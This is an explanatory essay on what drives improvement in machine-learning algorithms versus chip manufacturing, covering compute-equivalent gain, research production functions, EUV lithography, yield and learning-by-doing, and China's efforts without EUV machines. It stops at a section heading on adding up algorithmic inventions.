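# What drives better machine-learning algorithms, and how it differs from what drives better chips

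## What counts as an input to better algorithms or better chips

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These programs run on computer chips, which have improved roughly exponentially for decades. The density of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, has doubled about every two years. Learning methods have improved too. OpenAI calculated in 2020 that the best methods of 2019 could train an image classifier to a 2012 standard with one forty-fourth of the computing power needed in 2012.

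Improving algorithms and improving chips have both required researchers, machines, materials, electricity and a great deal of trial and error, though the two fields may not use these in the same proportions. Which inputs a field depends on most affects what could slow it down or speed it up. If better algorithms require little besides clever people, then hiring more of them (or building AI systems that do research) should make progress much faster. If they also require huge numbers of experiments on scarce hardware, a shortage of chips will soon limit what the extra researchers, human or AI, can achieve.

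### The two technologies

Researchers use "algorithm" broadly here. It covers the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations inside the model, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model's numerical settings (its parameters) after each batch of training examples. It also covers the rest of the training recipe, such as the parameters' starting values, the size of the adjustments and how large to make the model for a given amount of data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts everything except computing power as part of the algorithm.

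Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. In a language model, it rises as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. Loss never reaches zero, because nobody's next word is fully predictable.

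For chips, the unit to count is the transistor. In 1965, when the engineer Gordon Moore made the observation that became Moore's law, an integrated circuit had about 64 transistors; OpenAI notes that the iPhone 11 has a chip with 8.5 billion. Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. It describes a pattern in what the industry achieved, not a law of physics, and the doublings continued because companies kept putting more research effort into them. Manufacturers release the improvements in generations called process nodes, with names such as "7 nanometre" or "5 nanometre". These names once referred to a physical dimension on the chip but are now mostly labels.

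### Compute-equivalent gain

Algorithms have no obvious counterpart to a chip's transistor count. Gaining ten points on a mathematics test is a different achievement from gaining ten points on a general-knowledge quiz, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the common unit and named the measure compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match the old method's performance. If the old method takes 100 units of compute to reach a given loss and the new one takes 25, the gain is 4×. By this measure, algorithmic progress is any change of method that lets a model reach a given performance with less training compute.

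Davidson and colleagues do the calculation in the other direction. They give both methods the same compute, estimate how much compute the old method would need to match the new one's performance, and divide that by the compute both were given. In the example, if the new method did so well with the full 100 units that the old one would need 600 to match it, the gain would be 6×. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that people often conflate the two calculations.

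Gundlach and colleagues clear this up by treating the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), instead of a single number. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match it. The invented figures above are two points on one curve, *f*(100) = 4 and *f*(600) = 6. For some methods the curve is flat, and the direction of comparison makes no difference. For others it climbs, and those methods complicate the analysis below. The target level of performance also matters. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reports that in computer vision, the estimated time for the required compute to halve can differ tenfold between targets.

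### Inputs, outputs and correlates

An input is anything whose removal would slow the improvement of the technology. The output is the improvement itself, such as a better optimizer or a denser chip. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, in effect applies this test to computing power. Researchers have to run experiments to develop and test new methods, so a government that restricted compute might also slow algorithmic progress.

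Many things rise alongside progress without counting as inputs to it. Time is the most misleading of these. It doesn't improve algorithms by itself, though most estimates of algorithmic progress relate efficiency to the year. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent effect of time comes from compute budgets, which grew steadily over the same period. Money is only an indirect input, because it pays for the researchers and the chips.

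The test is hard to run because nobody can repeat a decade of research with half the experiments removed. The evidence for any particular input is therefore nearly always indirect.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was an early attempt to find out how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces. It surveyed logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that inputs are generally harder to measure than outputs. Even when a chess program belongs to one person, an outsider cannot tell how many hours that person spends on it, or how much of the insight came from the wider community of chess programmers. So she mostly collected outputs and used two workarounds. She assumed that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over a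 few years, so that any jump in progress must have another cause. She also subtracted the approximate share of progress due to faster hardware from the total, which left algorithmic gains 50 to 100 per cent as large as the hardware gains.

The subtraction is still useful, but the assumption of stable inputs now fits AI poorly, because the leading companies have lately been doubling or tripling their staff each year. The gap in the data also remains. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for figures on each input to AI research and found none for the computing power that labs use to run AI models as research assistants.

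### How inputs differ

Grace's survey also lists what went into one famous advance. In 2012 a team under Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, when everyone else's was about 25. The winning program, AlexNet, is the 2012 benchmark in OpenAI's calculation. In an email printed in the survey, the computer scientist Yann LeCun described the method as his own "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks added. He credited the victory to very fast code for graphics chips (GPUs), which let the team train a model in about a week on a single machine, to a large dataset, and to eight months of trying things out. LeCun had some reason to stress that the method was an old one of his, but if he is roughly right, the idea had been available for years and the missing inputs were code, hardware, data and experiments.

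Economists' distinction between stocks and flows helps explain why these inputs behave differently. A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment and lasts, such as the team's GPUs or the published literature on convolutional networks. A flow is an amount per month or per year, such as the team's eight months of work. Progress suffers at once when a flow is cut off, but when a stock stops growing there may be little visible effect for some time. For example, a laboratory that can buy no more chips can keep running experiments on the ones it has.

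Inputs differ in whether many people can use them at once. Any number of people can use a published method on the same day without leaving less for others. But a GPU that is busy with one team's experiment is not available to the next team, and a machine in a chip factory cannot print patterns on two wafers at once. Doubling the use of such a machine means buying a second one. This difference also explains Grace's trouble with the chess programmers, since borrowing an insight is free and so does not appear in anyone's accounts.

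People can write know-how down, build it into a machine, or carry it in their heads. Economists call it tacit knowledge when people can use it but haven't written it down, or can't. Know-how can also move between these forms. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to train a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older optimizer called stochastic gradient descent. They found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128 examples. Another group had published settings that worked (small batches and a particular momentum value), and with those the old optimizer came within a factor of 1.67 of the modern one. Before that publication, practitioners could use the settings only if they already knew them. A chip factory, by contrast, buys much of its know-how already built into equipment.

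### How inputs combine

A production function is a rule that takes the amounts of the inputs and gives the amount of output. Cunningham and colleagues start from a simple one by the economist Charles Jones:

*Ȧ* = *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level the technology has reached, *Ȧ* is how much it improves in a year and *L* is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is one half, a laboratory needs four times the staff to double the pace. The exponent 1−β measures how past progress affects further progress. If it is below 1, a staff of constant size makes shrinking percentage gains. Because *A* appears on both sides of the equation, last year's output is one of this year's inputs. OpenAI makes the same point in practical terms when it notes that more efficient training lets researchers do more experiments for the same money.

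Which inputs go into the formula is partly the modeller's choice, and plausible models can start from very different ones. Cunningham and colleagues begin with labour alone, then add AI systems, compute for experiments and compute for running AI models. The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has compute for experiments as its only input, and human researchers appear in an appendix.

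In practice, the inputs to better algorithms and better chips differ in how easily one can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, as gas heating makes up for a lack of firewood. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like a lock and its key. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

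The elasticity of substitution between researcher time and compute greatly affects how much research output grows when only one of them increases. Suppose a laboratory produces one unit of research from one unit of researcher time and one unit of experimental compute, weighted equally in the economists' standard formula. If researcher time rises 100-fold and compute stays fixed, output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises only to 1.98 and can never exceed 2, however much researcher time is added, because the two inputs are complements and compute has become a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research and found that the inputs were substitutes under one model and strong complements under another.

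### A larger training run

By the definition of algorithmic progress, a bigger training run does not seem to be an input to better algorithms. More training compute improves a model directly, and compute-equivalent gain is designed to exclude that effect. Cunningham and colleagues' diagrams show training compute feeding directly into what the model can do, and experiment compute feeding into the search for better methods.

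By a legitimate measure, algorithms can improve fast even when nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that settles on one design, a transformer with a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. The developer then only scales it up, with exponentially more compute each year. The design's compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before the transformer, but stays at 2× against an ordinary transformer. It seems best to treat the larger run as a separate cause that increases the gain from certain existing methods, and to be suspicious of any growth figure that comes without its baseline.

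Large runs are also needed to find out whether a method works at scale, and in that role they are an input in the full sense. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-dependent if it brings little benefit, or even does harm, at the usual level of compute but brings a large benefit at a higher one. A laboratory that could afford only small tests would discard such a method. It could also adopt a method that doesn't help at scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

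The sensible way to classify training runs is by purpose. A run made to learn something counts as experimental compute, however large it is, and the final run of a released model does not. The distinction is not always clean, because engineers also learn from final runs. How much this matters depends on how many methods have gains that grow with scale. The evidence on that is limited, since Gundlach and colleagues studied models with under 30 million parameters and extrapolated to far larger ones.

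### A cleaned dataset

Researchers disagree about whether better data counts as a better algorithm, and much of the arithmetic depends on the answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that tracks these gains, includes data quality. Davidson and colleagues assigned data cleaning a compute-equivalent gain, as they did for other techniques. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data has contributed far more than most of the strictly algorithmic changes of recent years, which would make "algorithmic progress" a poor name for what people have been measuring.

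*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers evidence that the effects of methods and data can be separated, at least at small scale, even if every method depends on its data. Patel and Han took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination, and scored them all on the same set of tests. Loss would not have been a suitable measure, since it depends on the text. Simply adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The gain from data was 12×, compared with 3.7× from recipes.

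The term "dataset" can cover the raw text, the filter applied to it, and the cleaned text that results. The raw text is an input, since a filter is useless without it. The filter is a method that its inventors can write down and others can copy, so it should count as an algorithm. The cleaned text is the output of one stage and an input to the next, like purified silicon in chipmaking. Patel and Han point out that most of their collections are selections from a single scrape of the web, so the method can improve only until it selects everything useful in that scrape.

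Synthetic data, text that an existing model generates for training another one, is harder to classify. As Epoch AI explains, analysts usually count only the compute that trains the new model and leave out the compute that went into the older, often larger one. The new model then appears to have needed little compute to reach its level of performance, and analysts record a large input of compute as an improvement in method.

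## Machines, materials and production experience: how a chip process is improved

Much of a chip factory's know-how comes built into the equipment it buys, but the factory still needs engineers, test wafers and a great deal of production to make its machines and materials work together. The mix of inputs changes as a new process moves from the laboratory to the factory.

A recent example is N2, the "2-nanometre" node of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC reports that in 2025 N2's developers moved from consolidating a baseline, one version of the process that runs consistently, to raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Volume production started the same year. TSMC was already working on the next two nodes, A16 and A14, and older nodes kept changing too. The 3-nanometre process was in its fourth year of production and had several newer variants,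 including one with simplified steps.

### From the transistor to the recipe

A transistor has a gate that switches the current in a channel on and off. In TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. TSMC's N2 process uses a new kind of transistor, whose channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets called nanosheets. The gate surrounds each sheet, which gives it better control of the current. The hard part was learning to make billions of these transistors nearly identical. The idea was probably not the constraint, because laboratories made transistors with surrounding gates decades ago.

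Making a transistor with a gate around stacked silicon sheets depends on deposition, which adds a thin film to the wafer, and etching, which removes material. The factory first lays down alternating films of silicon and silicon-germanium. It cuts the stack into strips, etches away the silicon-germanium to leave the silicon sheets suspended, and fills the gaps around them with the gate. The etch has to remove the silicon-germanium while removing very little silicon, and the gate film has to be equally thick above and below each sheet. A factory can't begin without machines that can do this and chemicals that are pure enough, so these are the first constraint. It then has to find the right temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times by running test wafers.

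Chipmakers measure and inspect wafers between the other steps. Metrology machines check the thickness of films and the alignment of each layer with the one below, and inspection machines look for defects. Without them, engineers would learn of a mistake only when the finished chips failed their electrical tests, often weeks later. The main constraint is usually the machines' speed. A single electron beam can reveal tiny defects but takes far too long to scan a whole wafer. The *Strategic report* of ASML, the Dutch company that also makes the leading lithography machines, describes a system with many beams that is now mature enough to consider for high-volume production.

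Integration combines all the steps into one recipe that sets their order and the machine settings. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, counted more than a hundred main steps and hundreds of individual operations in the processes used at the time. Steps interfere with each other. For example, heat from a late step can shift atoms placed by an early one. A new product often needs a new machine and a new recipe at the same time, and engineers may not understand either very well.

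Appleyard and colleagues wrote in 1996 that developing many of these steps depended on "art and know-how rather than science". The science has advanced since then, but chips have become much harder to make. In 2025 TSMC's engineers were still setting up a baseline for A14 and learning how to raise its yield. At this stage the scarce inputs are experiments and engineers experienced enough to interpret them. Extra machines help mainly by letting the engineers run more test wafers.

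### Lithography and extreme-ultraviolet light

Lithography prints the pattern for each layer. The factory coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film, and a machine called a scanner projects the image of a mask onto it. After development, the remaining resist protects parts of the wafer from the next etch. The finest repeating pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

half-pitch = *k* · λ / *NA*

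The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor *k* depends on the mask, the resist and the lighting. Engineers can reduce *k* to about 0.3, and the physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at *k* = 0.3 |
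|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

A DUV scanner can make finer patterns than the formula gives if the factory splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another. Engineers call this multiple patterning. It takes more machine time, and each extra pass adds defects and chances of misalignment.

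EUV light avoids most of those extra passes but is very hard to produce and control. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent remains after ten reflections. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) explains that the machines make the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at about 200,000 °C. The German company Carl Zeiss supplies the optics, and each mirror takes months to make.

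Weak light sources held EUV lithography back for years. Resist needs a certain dose of light, so a weak source means fewer wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives some of the history. ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and in 2012 sources from the American company Cymer still delivered only up to 11 watts during exposure. Cymer reached about 40 watts in 2013, and the early machines of ASML's later NXE:3400 series had 125 to 150. The measurement conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows almost no gain from 2007 to 2012.

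ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. The company told Reuters that it then needed nearly two decades and billions of euros of research before the first commercial chips appeared in 2019. Nikon and Canon, which had long dominated lithography, never managed to build a commercial EUV machine. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, cites their failure as evidence that brute force is not enough. He adds that the masks, the resist and the pellicles (thin membranes that keep dust off the masks) all have to suit the machine. TSMC did some of that work itself, and in 2025 its lithography researchers were still developing pellicles and mask blanks and reducing misalignment between layers.

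The machines have kept improving since factories began to use them. ASML's current standard model processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and ASML upgrades older machines at customers' factories. High-NA EUV took almost ten years to develop. By the end of 2025, customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA systems, and ASML was still qualifying them for high-volume production. Production experience therefore helps improve the machines as well as the recipes.

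Reuters puts the price of an EUV machine at around $250 million. This is consistent with ASML's 2025 sales, which averaged about €240 million per EUV system. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV systems that year, including four High-NA ones, and Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives revenue of €11.6 billion from EUV systems.

In lithography, machines are the limiting input, at least in the short run, and a chipmaker can't get as many as it wants just by spending more. The Korea Herald reports that Samsung ordered roughly 20 EUV machines for a single factory, which is over 40 per cent of the number ASML sold in 2025. ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, and a shortage of mirrors would delay a machine however many engineers were ready to assemble it.

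### Yield

A chip factory with all the necessary machines and a complete recipe can still produce mostly defective chips. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) report that as many as 90 per cent of chips may fail when a product is new, and that experience can reduce this to below 10 per cent. They cite an estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982.

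The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, independently of one another. If a chip has area *A* and the wafer has *D* fatal defects per square centimetre, the chip can expect *A* · *D* of them, and the probability that it has none is

yield = e^(−*A·D*)

For a chip of 1 cm², reducing the density of defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm² raises the yield from 61 to 90 per cent. On a wafer with room for 600 such chips, the number that work rises from about 364 to about 543. The factory gets 49 per cent more working chips from the same machines, materials and electricity.

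Defects reduce the yield of large chips far more than that of small ones. A chip of 8 cm², roughly the size of a large AI processor, has a yield below 2 per cent at 0.5 defects per cm² and 45 per cent at 0.1. A factory may therefore be able to make phone chips profitably on a new node well before it can do the same for large processors.

Defect densities from different steps add up, so the yields multiply. If a recipe has 500 operations and the target is a total of 0.1 defects per cm², each operation can contribute only 0.0002 on average, or about one fatal defect for every seven standard wafers. If a single etch contributes 0.2 defects per cm², that etch alone ruins 18 per cent of 1 cm² chips, however good the other 499 operations are.

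Real defects tend to cluster, which damages fewer chips than the same number spread evenly, so the simple model is often too pessimistic. It also leaves out errors that affect every chip, such as a layer that is slightly too thick. And it covers only what Appleyard and colleagues call die yield, the share of chips on finished wafers that work. Line yield is the share of wafers that make it through production. In a factory with a line yield of 95 per cent and a die yield of 90 per cent, about 86 per cent of the chips started end up working. Managers sometimes scrap doubtful wafers early to avoid hundreds more operations on chips that won't work, which lowers line yield.

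Engineers raise the yield mostly by finding the step at fault, which is easier when the factory is producing a lot of wafers. Suppose yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and a new setting raises the average by two. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain by the usual statistical standard, engineers need about 100 wafers at each setting. To detect a gain of one point, they need about 400. A factory in volume production processes that many wafers quickly, but a small pilot line may not, which is one reason some improvements have to wait until production starts.

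### How much companies learn from production

Economists measure the effect of production experience with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a chip falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a chip that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten.

For years the accepted learning rate for chips was 28 per cent. Irwin and Klenow traced it back through a 1983 government report to a 1974 magazine article and a comparison of average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975. Nobody had controlled for other possible causes of falling prices. Irwin and Klenow wanted a firmer estimate and wanted to know whether companies learn from their rivals' production.

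They used quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Leaving out the terms for chance and outside technical change, their model is

*c* = *v* · *E*^β

where *c* is a company's cost of making one more chip, *v* is a constant for that company, *E* is its experience and β is a negative number. The learning rate is 1 − 2^β, so a β of −0.32 gives 20 per cent. Experience is a weighted total:

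*E* = own output + α · (other domestic output) + γ · (foreign output)

All the outputs are cumulative. If α and γ were both 0, companies would learn only from their own production. If both were 1, a chip made anywhere would help every company equally.

No company published its costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from the market price, each company's market share and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. They also allowed for companies selling early chips below cost, since making those chips lowers the cost of later ones. Their estimates of the learning rate ranged from 10 to 27 per cent and averaged 20. Japanese companies learned no faster than others, although many Americans then believed they did.

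On average, α was 0.28 and γ was 0.32, so a chip made by a rival, domestic or foreign, added about 30% as much experience as one the company made itself. The spillovers were still substantial, because a company's rivals together made many more chips than it did. If a company has made 100 million chips and the rest of the world 400 million, a weight of 0.3 gives the company the equivalent of 220 million chips' experience, over half of it from other firms. These weights are less certain than the learning rates. Irwin and Klenow got precise estimates only by simplifying the model, and they note that if the simplification is wrong, it probably makes the spillovers look too large.

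Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found only marginal evidence of carry-over, and only in two of the seven generations they studied. This fits what engineers say about recipes. Much of what a factory learns concerns particular machines, masks and settings that a later process may not use, so companies have to rebuild a good part of their experience at every node.

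The 20 per cent probably includes more than practice, because companies also do research and buy better machines as their output accumulates. Irwin and Klenow had no data on research that companies did after starting production. They also mention a 1992 study by Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after allowing for current output and the passage of time. Their own simpler regressions of price on output still showed an effect after a similar adjustment, so I would not dismiss it, but its size is uncertain.

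Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, studied yields directly and found that they rise because engineers deliberately work to raise them, not just as a by-product of volume. Production supplies failed chips to learn from, but engineers still have to study them. The paper also found that when a new process entered a factory, learning on the existing processes suffered because engineers left to debug the new one. So even a factory full of machines can be short of engineers who know how to use them.

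### Moving a recipe from one factory to another

Companies often develop a process in one place and manufacture with it in another. Some knowledge is lost in the move because, as Hatch and Mowery explain, part of what engineers learn during development applies only where they learned it. New processes did better when the company had a dedicated development facility, and when that facility was close to the factory and had the same equipment.

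Intel took identical equipment unusually far with a policy called Copy Exactly! Its production factories reproduce the development factory's machines, settings, materials and layout as closely as they can, including details with no known effect on the chips. Engineers must justify any change before making it, even if it looks like an improvement. The National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) discusses Copy Exactly alongside Mowery's research on how companies introduce new processes.

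The policy is good evidence that the people who run a recipe don't fully understand it. If they knew which details mattered, they could copy those and choose the rest for convenience. But a company might copy harmless details even if it understood them fairly well, because copying can be cheaper than proving that a difference is safe. Copying also lets factories share solutions, since a fix that works in one should work in the others.

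IBM shared learning between plants in another way, by comparing their causes of yield loss. Irwin and Klenow quote a 1982 account by IBM engineers who did this regularly for a German plant and an American one making the same memory chip. The engineers could measure each cause separately, so they could see where the plants differed, and yields rose at both. Better measurement can therefore replace some of the copying, but only for problems that engineers have learned to measure.

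### Consortia and shared roadmaps

Rival companies do some of their research together. Sematech, an American consortium that began in 1987, worked on manufacturing technology with support from the US government, which worried about depending on foreign chips. Irwin and Klenow (1996) recount that the government at first promised matching funds for only five years and renewed them in 1993. In 1994 Sematech announced that it would stop relying on the money by the 1997 fiscal year.

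Spillovers between companies are an economic argument for such subsidies. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, reason that if a significant part of one company's production knowledge reaches its rivals, government support for research on manufacturing may be justified. A company that can't keep all the benefit of its research will tend to do too little of it. However, their 1994 estimates give two reasons for caution. Companies keep most of what they learn from each extra chip, so they already have a strong incentive to learn. The knowledge that does reach rivals spreads as easily abroad as at home, so a government that subsidises its own chipmakers partly subsidises foreign ones too.

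The Belgian research centre imec has a more international role. TSMC names it as a long-standing research partner, and ASML signed a new partnership agreement with it in 2025. A machine maker and its customers can use a centre like this to test equipment together before any of them commits a factory to it.

A new scanner is of little use until suitable resist, masks and inspection machines exist, and the companies that make these won't invest without some idea of when the scanner will arrive. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published joint roadmaps of what future nodes would need and roughly when. These probably helped suppliers avoid being ready years too early or too late, although nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without them.

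### What TSMC and ASML spend

TSMC spends far more on buildings and machines than on research. For ASML it is the other way round.

| 2025 | Research and development | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | NT$246.4 billion (about US$8 billion) | US$40.9 billion |
| ASML | €4.70 billion | €1.57 billion |

TSMC spent 6.5 per cent of its revenue on research, and ASML spent 14.4 per cent. TSMC's research spending was 21 per cent higher than in 2024. The table's capital spending figure for TSMC comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), which also reported in January that TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. ASML's capital spending figure covers property, plant and equipment.

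Most of TSMC's capital spending pays for capacity to make more chips, and a second factory running the same recipe doesn't in itself make the recipe better. Some of the spending does go towards improvement, because test wafers need machines too and larger output gives engineers more to learn from. The accounts don't separate these purposes, so we can't conclude from them that machines contribute five times as much as research to TSMC's progress.

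TSMC's research budget also leaves out much of the research behind its chips. When TSMC buys a scanner from ASML, part of the price pays for ASML's research, and part of what ASML pays Zeiss covers work on mirrors. Total research effort on chips has grown about 18-fold since the early 1970s, and much of it now takes place at companies that don't make chips. Within TSMC, central teams develop new nodes, while teams at individual factories mostly improve existing processes.

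### China without EUV

Export controls have come unusually close to removing one input, EUV machines, from Chinese chipmaking while leaving the others in place. According to Reuters, the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer there. If machines are the input that limits progress, Chinese chipmakers should have stalled at about the point where others switched to EUV, regardless of their money and talent.

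Chinese chip companies' progress has mostly stalled, though not completely. Using DUV scanners and multiple patterning, they claim to have reached nearly 3-nanometre capability, but The Korea Herald reports that most of their cutting-edge production remains at around 7 nanometres. The executive director of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association told the newspaper that EUV is effectively indispensable below that.

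The yield model helps explain why the workaround is so expensive. Suppose each printing pass, with the etching that follows it, adds 0.01 fatal defects per cm², and a chip has 20 layers with very fine patterns. With one EUV exposure per layer, these layers add 0.2 defects per cm², and a 1 cm² chip has a yield of 82 per cent. If DUV needs four passes per layer, they add 0.8, and the yield drops to 45 per cent. The factory also needs four times as many passes through its scanners. These figures are invented, and skilled engineers can reduce the defects per pass. A company with a rich customer or a patient government might still accept such costs for a long time, so the lack of EUV limits how many advanced chips China can make, and at what price, more than it limits which chips it can make.

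The export controls on China don't cleanly test how much EUV machines matter, because they also covered some DUV machines and Chinese chipmakers had less experience than TSMC to begin with. Those chipmakers might have remained behind even with unlimited access to EUV. Intel and Samsung use the same EUV machines as TSMC, yet ASML describes contract chipmaking as a market with a single major leader. Something other than access to the machines must explain that difference, and yield and accumulated experience are obvious candidates.

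China has responded by trying to build its own EUV scanner. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and was many times larger than ASML's machines, which are about the size of a school bus. It lagged behind them mainly because the team had trouble getting optics as good as those from Zeiss.

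Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinated thousands of engineers on the project across companies and state institutes. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from lithography machines while cameras filmed their desks, and they earned bonuses for success. The team could also buy and study old second-hand parts, but the people who spoke to Reuters said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees, who already knew how such a machine worked.

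Since then, progress has been clearest in the older technology. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV scanners. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, ASML sold 279 DUV systems of all kinds in 2025. Potkin's source expected the Chinese machine to need further testing and considered it far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan similarly said that making a handful of working machines is far from making machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of production runs.

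News about EUV has been more modest. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a light source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. Tom's Hardware reports that the company claims an output of more than 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but outsiders cannot check either figure. The company probably measured the power at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after mirrors have collected the light, so the usable power would be lower. Langdao Silex expects to need another three to five years to bring the source to market, and the source is only one part of a scanner.

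The lack of an EUV machine is clearly what limits a Chinese chipmaker choosing what to produce this year. Over a decade or more, the problem looks more like a shortage of knowledge and specialised suppliers, which money and engineers can reduce only slowly. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has one advantage ASML lacked in 2001, which is that it already knows commercial EUV works. If the 2030 estimate proves right, the Chinese team will have taken about five years to get from first light to working chips. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, but the standard it met in 2019 was much higher than producing a few working chips from a prototype.

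## What the measured gains in algorithms consist of

To explain what produces better algorithms, we first need to know which improvements were made and how much each contributed. The best-known estimate of the total comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that by 2023 better methods had improved language models as much as 22,000 times more training compute would have. The figure covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

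Later work suggests that most of the 22,000× gain came from two changes of method, whose benefit grew because training runs grew. If many separate inventions had produced the gain, researchers and their experiments would look like the main inputs. The 22,000× figure doesn't measure progress on tests, and better data explains much of that progress.

### Where the 22,000× comes from

Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 400 language models and could use 231 of them. The results were losses on three standard collections of text. Leaving out some details, they fitted this formula:

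*L* = *A* / (*N* · e^(*at*))^α + *B* / (*D* · e^(*bt*))^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *t* the date in years. *A*, *B*, α and β describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The constants *a* and *b* represent progress, because they let the formula treat a model published later as though it were larger. If a 2020 model has the same *N* and *D* as a 2016 model but a lower loss, the formula attributes the difference to the date.

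In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. Extending their estimates over 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of roughly 22,000×. (Gundlach and colleagues date the same figure to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset.) The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so even by this estimate, added compute contributed more than better methods.

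The 22,000× is therefore a residual, meaning what remains after subtracting the effect of bigger models and more text. It includes inventions, but also better data, more careful tuning and any mistake in the formula. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation and point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the longest halving time in that range would give a gain of about 190× and the shortest about 17 million×.

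The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since called this assumption clearly false in an essay for Epoch AI. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

### Adding up the inventions

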